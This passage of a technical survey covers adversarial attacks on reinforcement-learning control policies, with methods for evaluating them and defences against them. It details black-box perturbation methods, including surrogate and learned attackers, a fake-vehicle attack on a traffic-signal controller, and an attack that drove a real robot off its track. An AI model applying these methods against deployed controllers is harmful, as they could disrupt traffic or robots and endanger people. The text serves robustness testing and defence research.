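One trained policy is enough to show that an attack can work. Chance can't plausibly explain a car's reward falling from 571 to 12. It can't plausibly explain the lane-changing results either, even though Zhang, Azad and colleagues don't report how much their episodes varied. If rewards lie between 0 and 450, their standard deviation is at most about 225, so the difference between two averages over 100 episodes has a standard error of at most 32. The DQN lost 202 points and the DDPG policy lost 187, each roughly six times that maximum.

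But 100 episodes of one policy say very little about the next policy that the same developer trains. Training starts from random weights and involves random exploration, so two runs of the same program can produce policies with similar clean scores and quite different weaknesses. To estimate the damage to a typical policy, a tester has to train several and attack each one. With n policies, an average attacked reward of $\bar r$ and a standard deviation of s between policies, the usual 95% interval is

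$$\bar r \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t distribution and is large when n is small. With three policies the interval extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average, with six about 1.05, and with ten about 0.7. Suppose three attacked policies earn 60, 100 and 140. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 40, so the interval runs from about 1 to 199. That's enough to show heavy damage if the clean reward is 500, but useless for deciding whether another attack that leaves an average of 80 is stronger.

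The grid study used three random seeds. Liu, Lee and Sarkar used six, with 100 episodes per seed, which is a more reasonable minimum for comparing methods. But the number of seeds alone can be misleading. Huang, Jin and colleagues averaged over ten seeds, but they trained the policies beforehand and kept them fixed, so the seeds may have varied only the episodes.

Results are even harder to compare across studies. Liu, Lee and Sarkar found no black-box attack that researchers consistently use as a benchmark, partly because the methods make different assumptions about what a query reveals. The four finite-difference studies have no task in common. Only Pan and colleagues attacked image policies, so the evidence that finite differences can match exact gradients on images comes from one group. Most of that evidence is from budgets at which both the finite-difference and exact-gradient attacks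 did nearly all the damage they could.

A tester can compare attacks much more precisely with the same number of runs by starting each run from the same conditions. In the lane-changing simulator, the other cars start in new random positions every time, so some of the difference between two averages comes from traffic. Resetting the simulator to the same starting positions for the clean run, the noise run and the attack removes much of that variation. Wang and colleagues got the same benefit by testing every method on the same 52 recorded trips. It also helps to include budgets small enough that the attack removes only about half of the reward, because a better gradient estimate, loss or step rule can make a visible difference at those budgets.

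## Telling a robust policy from a failed attack

If an attack at ε = 0.01 leaves a policy's return unchanged, either no allowed perturbation does much harm or the attack missed the ones that do. The return is the same in both cases, so the tester has to examine the attack itself. A successful attack is easier to interpret, because if any perturbation within the budget makes the episode fail, the policy is fragile, however crude the method that found it.

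### How attacks fail on fragile policies

Most failures leave a recognisable trace in the query results or in the attack's progress.

| Problem | Sign | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Flat or saturated scores | Different probes return exactly the same scores | Q-values or log probabilities instead of probabilities |
| Rounded scores | Differences are zero or whole multiples of one step | A larger h, or moving many inputs at once |
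| Random outputs | Repeated queries disagree | A fixed random seed, or averaging |
| Poor loss | The loss improves but the action stays the same | The margin, or another loss |
| Too few steps or queries | Damage is still rising when the attack stops | Twice as many of each |
| Unstable gradients | Successive steps point in conflicting directions | A larger h, or a search without gradients |

Saturation can completely hide a weakness in the two-input policy. Multiplying both action values by 100 raises A's lead on the clean observation to 13.2, but an attacker who reports (0.75, 0.45) still switches the policy from A to B. With h = 0.01, an interface that gives probabilities to four decimals returns 1.0000 for A on all four central-difference probes, so both estimated slopes are zero.

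Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are uninformative but harmful inputs still exist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) warns that a defence may rely on masking even when its designers tried hard to avoid it. This can happen because training against a gradient attack rewards any change that makes the attack fail, including one that only spoils the gradients. The paper proposes measuring how much a network masks its gradients, instead of treating masking as present or absent.

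### Checking the queries and the slopes

The quickest check is to send the same observation several times. If the scores differ, either the policy or the interface adds randomness, or the policy has a memory that each query changes. Resetting the memory before every query distinguishes randomness from memory.

Randomness in a policy can make an attack fail by increasing the number of queries it needs. Suppose a robot's controller samples its torque from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the mean torque differs by 0.02 between the two probes of one sensor reading. With n queries at each probe, the measured difference has a standard error of $0.1\sqrt{2/n}$. Reducing that to 0.01, half the difference between the probes, takes n = 200, which is 400 queries for one reading and 6,800 for all 17 of HalfCheetah's readings. In a simulator, the tester can give both probes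 the same random seed. If the controller then adds the same random draw to each torque, the noise cancels and one query at each probe is enough.

The next check is to vary h around the value given by the error formula, say from 0.001 to 0.1. A good estimate barely changes over part of that range. If the estimate is exactly zero for small h and then jumps, the interface is probably rounding. If the estimate grows about tenfold whenever h shrinks tenfold, and its sign keeps changing, random noise dominates. A smooth drift at large h comes from curvature.

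A tester with the weights can then compare the estimate with the exact gradient, and rerun the attack using the exact one. If that attack succeeds where the other failed, the estimate was at fault. If both fail, the policy may be robust, but the loss may also be poor, or the exact gradient may be useless. Take a loss that rises steadily apart from small ripples:

$$L(x) = x + 0.01\sin(500x)$$

The loss $x + 0.01\sin(500x)$ rises overall, but its exact slope, $1 + 5\cos(500x)$, is negative at about 44% of points. A central difference with h = 0.05 always gives a value between 0.8 and 1.2, because the probes are far enough apart to average out the ripples. On a loss like this, the black-box attack is stronger than one that uses exact gradients. So when the estimated and exact gradients disagree, the exact one isn't necessarily better for the attack.

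### Checking the attack as a whole

Adding random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbation tests both the attack and the policy. If the noise does more harm than the attack, the attack's directions are worse than random and something is broken. But a policy that withstands noise may still be vulnerable to attack. On three Atari games, Wang found that PPO policies resisted random perturbations, while three PGD attacks with the same ε almost disabled them.

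Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, measured this gap for Pong by increasing ε until the policy lost the game. An ordinary image policy lost at an ε of 18.7 under uniform random noise, and at 0.38 under PGD with a limit on the largest change to any pixel. These figures must be on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, because some other values in the table would exceed the whole range on a 0 to 1 scale. Random noise therefore had to be about 49 times as large as the PGD perturbation to make the policy lose.

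Raising ε until the policy fails can help to expose a failed attack even without a noise comparison. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.5 lets the attacker turn every frame the same shade of grey. If the return under an attack at ε = 0.5 is much higher than the return measured on grey frames, the attack is weaker than one available to any attacker. The return under the best possible attack also can't rise as ε grows, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. In tests by Nie and colleagues, one policy for the Atari game RoadRunner scored 39,766 at ε = 3/255 and 40,905 at 5/255. With an error of about 1,200 on each figure, this rise is probably noise, but a larger one would suggest a failed attack.

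If the attack still fails, the tester should change the loss and then try a search that doesn't use gradients. The loss mattered in the walking-robot results, where minimising the critic's forecast hardly affected two robots that lost about four fifths of their return to another attack. Unstable gradients don't affect a random search such as SimBA or Square Attack, but it can fail for other reasons, as Square Attack did on Reacher Hard, so more than one such search is worth running.

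All these attacks choose each perturbation without planning ahead. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) notes that, once the policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is a Markov decision process. A tester with a simulator can therefore train a second policy to choose the perturbations, giving it a reward of −r whenever the policy under attack earns r. This attacker can make a change that does no immediate harm in order to cause a serious mistake later.

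Learned attackers are sensitive to their training settings. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found that the settings that produce the strongest attackers against one agent are often ineffective against another. A tester who tunes an attacker on an undefended policy and reuses its settings on a defended one may therefore overestimate how much the defence helps. Andam and colleagues tried 2,328 learned attackers against each agent, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work.

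### Reporting the return

The tester should report the lowest return any attack achieved, since a real attacker would use the best one available. But when many attacks are compared using noisy averages, the lowest average tends to underestimate that attack's true return. If 2,328 attacks were all equally strong, the lowest measured return would typically be about 3.5 standard errors below the true return. Rerunning the selected attack on fresh episodes corrects this bias.

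Each of Wang's averages covers 2,500 episodes: five separately trained policies, ten environment seeds for each policy, and 50 episodes per seed. The sample size for predicting how a newly trained policy would behave is still five, because all the episodes come from the same five policies.

Checking someone else's claim is harder because research groups use different code and test procedures. *RoAd-RL* (2026) describes robustness testing in reinforcement learning as fragmented and hard to reproduce, and offers a shared library of attacks and defences like those that researchers on image classifiers have had for years. Andam and colleagues released another such library. Shared code makes it easier to run several attacks, though it won't show whether an attack suits a particular policy.

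### Classifiers with misleading gradients

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026), Zou, Singelée and colleagues show why it is risky to rely on a single gradient attack. They trained some image classifiers with ordinary supervised learning and others by policy gradient, which makes rewarded actions more likely. For the policy-gradient classifiers, each image was a one-step task in which the action was a label and the reward was 1 if the label was correct. These classifiers picked a random label half the time to explore.

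The main tests used a six-layer network and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The figures are the percentages of images that each network classified correctly:

| Attack | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| PGD on the network itself | 5.0 | 55.8 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| Square Attack | 11.6 | 12.0 |
| PGD images made on the supervised network | 5.8 | 8.3 |
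| PGD images made on the reinforcement-learning network | 48.5 | 48.8 |

(The no-attack and PGD figures come from one experiment and the others from two more, in which the clean accuracies were almost the same where the paper gives them.)

Against plain PGD, the reinforcement-learning network looks eleven times as accurate, but this advantage almost disappears under Auto-PGD and the gradient-free Square Attack. The last two rows are the clearest evidence of masking. PGD images made with the reinforcement-learning network's own gradients left its accuracy at 48.8%, while images made on a different network reduced it to 8.3%. So harmful images existed within the budget, but PGD didn't find them using the network's own gradients.

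To find out why, Zou and colleagues measured the input gradients of both networks. On clean images, the average gradient length was only about 10% smaller for the reinforcement-learning network (1.95) than for the supervised network (2.16). During the attack, it was about 0.1 for the reinforcement-learning network and 0.6 for the supervised one. They also compared the direction of each PGD step with the previous one using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. It stayed around 0.8 for the supervised network but fell to around −0.2 for the reinforcement-learning network, so successive steps partly cancelled.

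PGD's large budget was itself a reason to doubt the network's apparent robustness. PGD could move each image by a straight-line distance of up to 7.0, which averages about 32 grey levels per value across the 3,072 values. It took 250 steps of 0.3, enough to cover that distance ten times over. If a classifier is still right more than half the time under such a large budget, the attack probably failed. The supervised network also did better against Auto-PGD than against PGD, which suggests that Auto-PGD had a smaller budget. If so, Auto-PGD broke the reinforcement-learning network with a smaller budget than PGD had.

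These networks treated each image as a separate task, so no decision affected the next observation. For control policies, Huang and colleagues found in 2017 that Atari policies trained with two policy-gradient methods, TRPO and A3C, seemed more resistant than DQNs, though all were vulnerable. This appears to fit the pattern, but their attacks used gradients, so the difference could have come from either robustness or gradient masking.

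However, PGD has worked against policies trained with PPO, which is also a policy-gradient method. It almost disabled Wang's policies, and it defeated Barbara and colleagues' ordinary Pong policy with perturbations of less than half a grey step. The gradients in these cases were clearly good enough for an attacker. The June finding is therefore a reason to check the gradients of any policy, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning generally produces control policies with misleading gradients.

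### Retraining on attacked observations

The most obvious defence is adversarial training, which trains the policy on perturbed observations. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) attributes an early version for DQNs to Behzadan and Munir. This version periodically adds perturbed states to the stored experience from which the network learns.

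Zhang, Azad and colleagues retrained their lane-changing policies while attacking every observation. These are average rewards over 100 episodes:

| Policy | Test | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | No attack | 310.6 | 149.3 |
| DQN | Under attack | 108.2 | 111.1 |
| DDPG | No attack | 232.8 | 91.2 |
| DDPG | Under attack | 45.4 | 62.4 |

The DQN gained about 3 points under attack and lost 161 without one. DDPG gained 17 under attack and lost 142 without one. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance.

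The attack removed 65% of the DQN's reward before retraining and 26% afterwards. For DDPG, the figure fell from 80% to 32%. Most of this decrease comes from the retrained policies earning less reward even without the attack, so the percentages make the defence look more successful than it was. A robustness claim should therefore include the actual return with and without the attack.

Zhang, Azad and colleagues suggest that the policies overfitted to the perturbed observations. The retraining was also short, at 5,000 steps for the DQN and 10,000 for DDPG. The attack had no firm limit on perturbation size, so some perturbations may have removed information that the policy needed to drive.

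Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, address that last problem. Their example is an agent crossing a narrow bridge. On open ground it can recover from a badly distorted observation, but the same distortion on the bridge makes the crossing impossible, and an agent that always fails has nothing to learn from. They therefore adjust the attack's strength to the situation, so that an agent adapted to the attack could still achieve

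$$Q_{\text{attack}} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

Here $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the value under the strongest allowed attack, and α, which is unrelated to the PGD step size, is a number between 0 and 1. If the clean value is 100, the worst is 20 and α is 0.6, the policy must still be able to achieve a value of at least 68 under the attack. In practice, a separate network estimates the return for each attack strength, and the method looks for the largest strength that meets this condition. It then samples around that strength, so training also includes some weaker and some stronger attacks.

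Schott, Gherbi and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with three training seeds. Policies trained against a fixed attack strength withstood that strength but did worse against much weaker or stronger attacks. Training on random strengths protected against a wider range. Training on reward-preserving attacks with α = 0.6 did better than both at every nonzero strength tested, and kept a higher return on clean observations than training on random strengths. The fine-tuning took 30 million steps, thousands of times more than in the lane-changing study, so that study's poor results are weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

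The main comparison tested policies with the same type of attack used in training, a single step using exact gradients through the actor and critic. Other attacks in the paper's appendix showed the same trends. Tests with a gradient-free search and learned attackers would make the results more convincing, because training against a single-step gradient attack can lead to gradient masking.

Other methods avoid running attacks during training. Andam and colleagues' method, Advis, first computes limits on how far any allowed perturbation could shift the policy's output. It uses these limits to calculate how likely each recorded action would be in the worst case, then reweights ordinary training episodes to estimate the return under attack. Advis then trains the policy to raise that estimate or narrow its gap to the clean return. Andam and colleagues report that, against their large set of attackers,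 Advis achieved better worst-case returns than earlier methods on simulated robots.

In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same three researchers explain why several training penalties work better together. They derive upper bounds on how much return an attacker can remove. Each bound contains one of two existing penalties plus a third, which measures how much a perturbation can change the action probabilities. Reducing only one of these terms can let the other grow. The researchers also correct the constant in the bound by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, though the correction makes almost no difference at γ = 0.99.

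### Policies with bounded sensitivity

A network can also limit its own sensitivity by design. A function f is Lipschitz with constant K if

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le K\,\|x-y\|$$

for every pair of inputs, so its output can never change more than K times as much as its input. Pattanaik and colleagues had an early hint that smoothness helps. In their tests, a Q-learning agent built from smooth bumps, called radial basis functions, withstood attacks better than one with a deep network. They suggested that the deep network's "jerky" output might explain the difference.

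Nie and colleagues built SortRL, a policy with K = 1 under the largest-change norm. If no input changes by more than ε, no action's score can change by more than ε. In the worst case, the preferred action's score falls by ε and the next-best action's rises by ε, so no allowed perturbation can change the action if the margin is larger than 2ε. Fixing K at 1 also prevents the network from doubling its margins just by doubling all its scores, which an ordinary network could do without becoming any more robust.

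SortRL trains a policy to copy an existing policy's actions on clean observations, and uses a second loss to widen the margins. Nie and colleagues compared it with ordinary policies and other defences under ten-step PGD. SA-DQN is the defence by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, and RADIAL trains policies to reduce an upper bound on the loss under attack. The last column gives the share of actions that provably can't change at ε = 1/255.

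| Game and policy | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 | Guaranteed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −20.9 | 0% |
| Pong, A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −17.9 | 0% |
| Pong, SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.8 | 100% |
| Pong, RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.5% |
| Pong, SortRL | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
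| RoadRunner, A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 | 0% |
| RoadRunner, SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 60.2% |
| RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 99.4% |
| RoadRunner, SortRL | 43,697 | 44,596 | 39,766 | 40,905 | 99.98% |

These defences did far better than the lane-changing retraining, and SortRL lost little or nothing on clean observations. In Pong, the undefended A3C policy and SA-DQN have identical scores up to ε = 3/255. At 1/255, SA-DQN's score is guaranteed by a proof that no perturbation of that size can change any of its actions. A3C has no such guarantee, so its perfect score could mean either that the policy is robust at that budget or that PGD failed. Both policies collapse at 5/255, which a test that stopped at 3/255 would have missed.

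At larger budgets, the evidence for SortRL's robustness comes from attacks. Nie and colleagues also used 30-step PGD and single gradient steps from several random starts, both of which depend on gradients. In the game Freeway, SortRL scored 27.2 at ε = 20/255, compared with 33.9 without an attack and 21.2 for the best earlier defence. Nie and colleagues also cite Korkmaz's finding that adversarially trained policies can remain sensitive to disturbances not designed for any particular policy. For example, a guarantee for small changes to each pixel doesn't cover a large change in brightness.

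Barbara and colleagues limited sensitivity under the straight-line norm instead, and compared several ways of building such networks for Pong. The table gives the average smallest ε that made the policy lose, so higher is better:

| Policy | Limit K | Score without attack | Random noise | PGD, largest-change limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | None | 20.1 | 18.7 | 0.38 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | −18.7 | Not tested | Not tested |
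| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 14.8 | 21.5 | 0.49 |
| Sandwich layers | 10 | 19.5 | 35.0 | 2.08 |
| Sandwich layers | 100 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 0.63 |

Spectral normalisation, a common method, limits each layer separately. The product of these limits greatly overestimates the whole network's sensitivity, so a strict limit leaves the network too restricted to learn the game. Sandwich layers use a tighter calculation. With K = 10, PGD needed more than five times the budget against them, and the policy's score fell by about half a point.

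The Pong attacks only tried to change the policy's output as much as possible, so an attack with a better loss might succeed with a smaller ε. Barbara and colleagues used a stronger test on a simulated pendulum. They had gradients for the simulator as well as the policy, so the attack could directly minimise the reward over 50 steps at a time. The policy with K = 4 kept the pendulum upright under an attack that made the ordinary policy fail, and its reward without an attack was almost the same (−157 compared with −153). With K = 3, performance got worse, probably because balancing a pendulum requires some sharp changes in torque.

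A finite-difference attacker would measure small slopes on any of these policies, much as it would on a saturated one. But a Lipschitz limit keeps the slopes small across the whole perturbation budget, whereas saturated scores can be flat at the clean observation and change sharply a short distance away.

### Smoothing and hidden scores

One of the two defences called "smoothing" adds a penalty during training if nearby observations lead to different outputs. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, applied this to offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from recordings. On a simulated walker, they attacked an existing method at 100 values of ε between 0 and 0.15. Adding their smoothing loss made that method considerably more robust, especially to larger perturbations.

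Smoothing can also spread a high value from a safe situation to a dangerous one that the recordings don't include. Yang and colleagues counter this by training several Q-networks and lowering the estimated value wherever the networks disagree. Their walker attack maximises the difference between the action distributions on clean and perturbed observations, and their policy penalty keeps that same difference small. An attack with a different goal is a more demanding test, and their main experiments use several types of attack.

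The other defence, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of each observation and combines the policy's outputs. It can provide a guarantee, but repeated queries give different results unless the number of copies is large. If the policy averages 100 copies, one central-difference estimate on a single 84 × 84 plane takes about 1.4 million network evaluations instead of 14,112. An attack that fails because it ran out of queries does not show that the averaging removed the weakness. The tester should measure how the damage grows with more queries, and also try perturbations computed against the policy without the noise.

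Hiding the scores is the weakest of these defences. Returning only the action's name, or rounded scores, can defeat finite differences, but it doesn't change how the policy responds to observations. A budget of about 0.041 is enough to change the two-input policy's action whether the interface returns full scores, rounded scores or none. A developer can therefore test the policy by running the attack on the full scores. If the attack succeeds, the interface was only making the weakness harder to find, and an attacker with a good enough surrogate might find it without any scores.

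## Attacks for when the policy cannot be queried freely

Finite differences require numerical outputs and, for image inputs, thousands of queries per decision. A tester who lacks either can use other attacks. Some of these also do more damage than finite differences, usually because the attacker trains a model beforehand instead of querying the policy at every decision.

### When the policy returns only an action

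If an interface returns only the chosen action, most small probes don't change it. But at the boundary between two actions, even a tiny probe in the right direction does. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses this to attack image classifiers that return only a label.

Their attack starts from an input that already gets a different answer. Against a policy, this could be a frame from another point in the game where the policy chose a different action. The attack then repeats three steps:

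1. Search between the altered input and the clean one, halving the interval each time, until the input is almost on the boundary.
2. Send B probes a short distance δ from that point in random directions $u_b$, and estimate which direction leads away from the preferred action.
3. Move in that direction, with a smaller step if the preferred action returns.

The estimate in the second step is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

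where φ is 1 if the policy chooses a different action and −1 if it still chooses $a^*$.

For the two-input policy, whose clean observation is (0.8, 0.5), the attacker can start from (0.8, 0.2), where the policy chooses B. Halving finds the boundary at (0.8, 0.368), a change of 0.132. For simplicity, the attacker here probes each input up and down instead of in random directions. Raising either input gives A and lowering either gives B, so the attacker lowers both by 0.132, reaching (0.668, 0.236). The attacker then pulls both inputs back towards their clean values, and the policy keeps choosing B until the change is only about 0.041. This is the smallest budget that works, and the attacker finds it without seeing a score.

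The lack of scores reduces the value of each probe surprisingly little. If the boundary is flat around the starting point and all $d$ = 7,056 pixels of an image are equally steep, each sign estimated from $B$ probes is correct with probability about $\Phi(\sqrt{2B/(\pi d)})$. With 1,234 probes, a signed step then has 26% of the effect it would have if every sign were correct. The same number of score queries in random directions gives 23% with central differences and 32% with one-sided differences.

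The attack needs the extra queries because it repeats the estimate as it moves back from a distant starting point. Ten rounds of 1,000 probes would take a little over 10,000 queries for one decision. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so those queries would have taken almost six minutes.

The probes also have to be small, because the paper's error bound requires δ to shrink in proportion to 1/d. The halving search must end less than δ from the boundary. An interface that accepts only 8-bit images may not allow such small probes.

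HopSkipJump searches for the smallest change to the observation that alters the policy's action, so a tester checks afterwards whether that change is within ε. It can also search for the smallest change that causes a particular harmful action.

### When scores are available but slopes are unreliable

Rounding, kinks and gradient masking can leave an attacker with scores but no useful gradient. The genetic algorithm in *Minimalistic Attacks* doesn't need a gradient because it only compares perturbations. Each candidate perturbation lists a few pixels and their new grey values. The search starts with ten candidates, keeps the two with the best margin between action probabilities, and replaces the rest with recombined and randomly changed candidates. It stops when the action changes or after 400 queries, which is less than 3% of the queries needed for one central-difference estimate on a single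 84 × 84 plane.

The attack needed to change very few pixels. On Breakout, changing one pixel in the attacked frames reduced the reward of policies from four training methods by more than half. On Qbert, changing two pixels reduced a DQN's score from 10,000 to zero. In one Breakout test that targeted only selected frames, the attack changed a single pixel in an average of six frames out of 535, and the DQN's reward fell from 224 to 13.7.

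These results can't be compared directly with finite-difference attacks at a small ε, because this attack can change a chosen pixel from black to white. A proof that no perturbation within ε = 1/255 changes the policy's action doesn't rule out this attack. A tester who cares about isolated faulty pixels should run it even if a finite-difference attack has failed.

Consecutive frames are similar, so the search can start from the last successful perturbation. On some frames, that perturbation worked immediately.

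### When no queries are possible

An attacker who can't query the policy can compute exact gradients on a surrogate and apply the resulting perturbation to the real policy. If g is the policy's gradient and $\tilde g$ the surrogate's, a small signed step changes the policy's loss by about

$$-\epsilon \sum_i g_i\,\operatorname{sign}(\tilde g_i)$$

The attack transfers if the surrogate's gradient has the right signs for the inputs that matter most to the policy. Matching the policy's actions on clean observations doesn't guarantee this. Suppose $x_2$ hardly varies in the attacker's recordings of the two-input policy. A surrogate that uses only $x_1$ could predict every recorded action correctly. An attack computed from it would change only $x_1$ and fail at a budget of 0.05, because the policy switches to B only if both inputs fall.

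The simplest surrogate is another policy trained for the same task. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of an attacker who faces an unknown PPO policy in a pole-balancing task and trains a DQN to stand in for it. The attacker has to complete a full training run first, but the attack then needs no queries. In tests by Pan and colleagues, attacks transferred from such a surrogate did about as well as finite differences overall, with large differences between environments.

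Fan and colleagues combined a surrogate with their 20 recordings of safe behaviour. They trained three models:

- A surrogate policy learned the task in a matching environment.
- A constraint model learned to give low scores to situations from the safe recordings and high scores to those that the surrogate reached.
- A dynamics model learned to predict the next observation from the current one and an action.

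At each decision, the attack takes 25 PGD steps on these models to find a perturbation that makes the surrogate choose an action whose predicted outcome scores highly. The dynamics model receives the clean observation, so the perturbation affects the predicted outcome only by changing the action.

The next table shows the average number of unsafe steps per episode at ε = 0.10. Episodes last up to 300 steps. Without an attack, the averages were below one. The attack in the last column used the real policy's gradients instead of the surrogate's.

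| Task | Random noise | Surrogate's gradients | Policy's own gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39.1 | 96.8 | 100.7 |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 43.2 | 68.8 |
| DroneRun | 128.8 | 65.6 | 267.1 |

On CarCircle, the attack worked almost as well with the surrogate as with the real policy. On DroneRun, the surrogate made the attack weaker than random noise. The same constraint and dynamics models worked very well there with the policy's own gradients, so the problem was the surrogate. A tester who had only the surrogate result might have concluded that the drone was fairly robust. Over all tasks and budgets, the attack beat random noise in 12 of 15 conditions.

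The attack can also be built from recordings of other policies trained for the same task. When Fan and colleagues did this, the median damage was 1.03 times that of the attack built from the target's own recordings. Keeping one controller's logs secret therefore gives little protection if similar recordings are public.

They also attacked a small wheeled robot by altering the encoded camera image inside its software. The attack using the surrogate's gradients drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, and random noise did so in none of five. A simpler attack that maximises the change in action transferred less well. It succeeded in 4 of 10 runs with the surrogate's gradients and in all five with the policy's own gradients.

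### A poor surrogate that worked

*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman, 2026) seems to show that even a poor copy of a policy is enough to attack it. The target is a PPO controller for a simulated junction in Cologne. The controller uses vehicles' reports to get the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time in eight lanes, then chooses which lanes get a green light. The attacker sees the two lanes on one approach and the chosen light phase, and can report extra vehicles in those lanes.

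A surrogate trained on this partial view predicted the controller's choice 79% of the time. One trained on all eight lanes was right 99% of the time. These are the average waiting times in seconds, compared with 5.3 without an attack:

| Attack | 10 false vehicles per lane | 20 false vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate with 99% accuracy | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| Surrogate with 79% accuracy | 15.4 | 27.2 |
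| Always report the maximum | 17.5 | 28.4 |
| Random number of false vehicles | 9.8 | 16.2 |

The two surrogates did similar damage, although a formal test didn't establish that they were equivalent to within two seconds. But a fixed rule with no model of the controller did at least as well as either. The attack can change only two numbers, and can only increase them, so there is almost nothing for a surrogate to get wrong. This result is weak evidence about image policies, for which a surrogate must get thousands of signs right.

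Better access to the controller wouldn't have helped much either. In a separate comparison with ten false vehicles per lane, an attack that used the controller's exact gradients under the same restrictions raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds, compared with 16.4 for the surrogate attack. Finite differences could hardly do better than exact gradients here. Without the restrictions, the exact-gradient attack raised the average wait to 56.4 seconds. A tester should therefore check whether the attacker's physical limits already make the best move obvious before estimating gradients.

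### Training an attacker to plan ahead

The attacks described so far choose each perturbation for its immediate effect. An attacker trained on the negative of the policy's reward can plan ahead. Russo and Proutiere (2019) train such an attacker in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*. It sees the true state $s$ and, as its action, chooses a false state $\bar s$ within the budget. It needs to run the policy and see the states and rewards, but not the policy's weights or scores.

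The attacker's choice is hard because there are as many possible actions as false observations. For a policy that always takes the same action on the same observation, one identity makes the problem much smaller:

$$Q_{\text{attacker}}(s,\bar s) = -\,Q_{\text{policy}}\bigl(s,\pi(\bar s)\bigr)$$

The Q-value on the right assumes that the attack continues. Two false observations that cause the same action are therefore worth the same to the attacker, so it can learn values for the policy's few actions instead of for every possible image.

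Russo and Proutiere trained their attacker with DDPG and compared it with the gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues. These are the changes in return at ε = 0.05, against the policy used to train the attacker:

| Task | Gradient attack | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar, discrete actions | −14.5% | −49.9% |
| CartPole | −6.3% | −16.5% |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | −1.0% | −10.4% |
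| LunarLander, continuous actions | +0.4% | −17.9% |

The gap on the two continuous tasks may overstate the benefit of planning, because the published gradient attack contains the critic error that Zhang and colleagues later corrected.

A trained attacker may also do less damage to policies it was not trained on. Russo and Proutiere see no real difference between policies, but in discrete MountainCar the loss was 49.9% on the policy used for training and averaged 28.5% over three policies. In CartPole, the two figures were almost the same.

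For Pong, the attacker reduced each image to four numbers giving the positions of the ball and the two paddles. At each step, the attacker could move one of these positions by one pixel. After 500 training episodes, the policy's score had fallen from the maximum to almost the minimum. This attack works only if the attacker can describe the image with a few numbers and redraw it from them.

Later methods also take earlier perturbations into account. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack* reports that this does about 3% more damage than an existing attack that learns from rewards. This small gain suggests that most of the benefit comes from learning from the return.

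### SEBA

Learning by trial and error is much harder if the attacker has to choose all 21,168 values of an image. SEBA, which Huang, Jin and colleagues tested on robots controlled from images, trains a network to produce the whole perturbation. It has three main parts:

- The value model, called a shadow Q model, learns to predict the reward the policy will collect if the attack continues.
- The generator turns a clean image into a perturbation of at most 8/255, and learns to produce altered images to which the value model gives low values.
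- The world model learns to predict the next image and reward, so that some of the training can use imagined steps instead of the simulator.

A fourth network is trained to distinguish altered images from clean ones, which pushes the generator towards less visible changes. Removing this network made the altered images look less natural but had little effect on the damage the attack did.

The policy is a black box, so no gradient can pass through its action. As printed, the generator's gradient comes only from the altered image inside the value model. This resembles the attack that minimised V(o+η) and barely affected two of the walking robots. SEBA differs because its value model trains on altered images and the rewards that followed, so it can learn which alterations lead to bad actions. When Huang, Jin and colleagues trained the value model on clean images instead, the attack left a reward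 of 118 on Walker Walk, compared with 36 for the full method. (One formula in the paper gives the generator's gradient with the wrong sign. The loss function has the right one.)

The results below include OPTIMAL, an earlier attacker that learns by trial and error:

| Task | No attack | OPTIMAL | SEBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859.3 | 271.7 | 1.6 |
| Walker Walk | 944.3 | 631.3 | 35.7 |
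| Walker Run | 718.2 | 325.9 | 17.1 |
| Reacher Hard | 870.9 | 592.6 | 0.3 |
| Hopper Stand | 849.6 | 331.9 | 1.3 |

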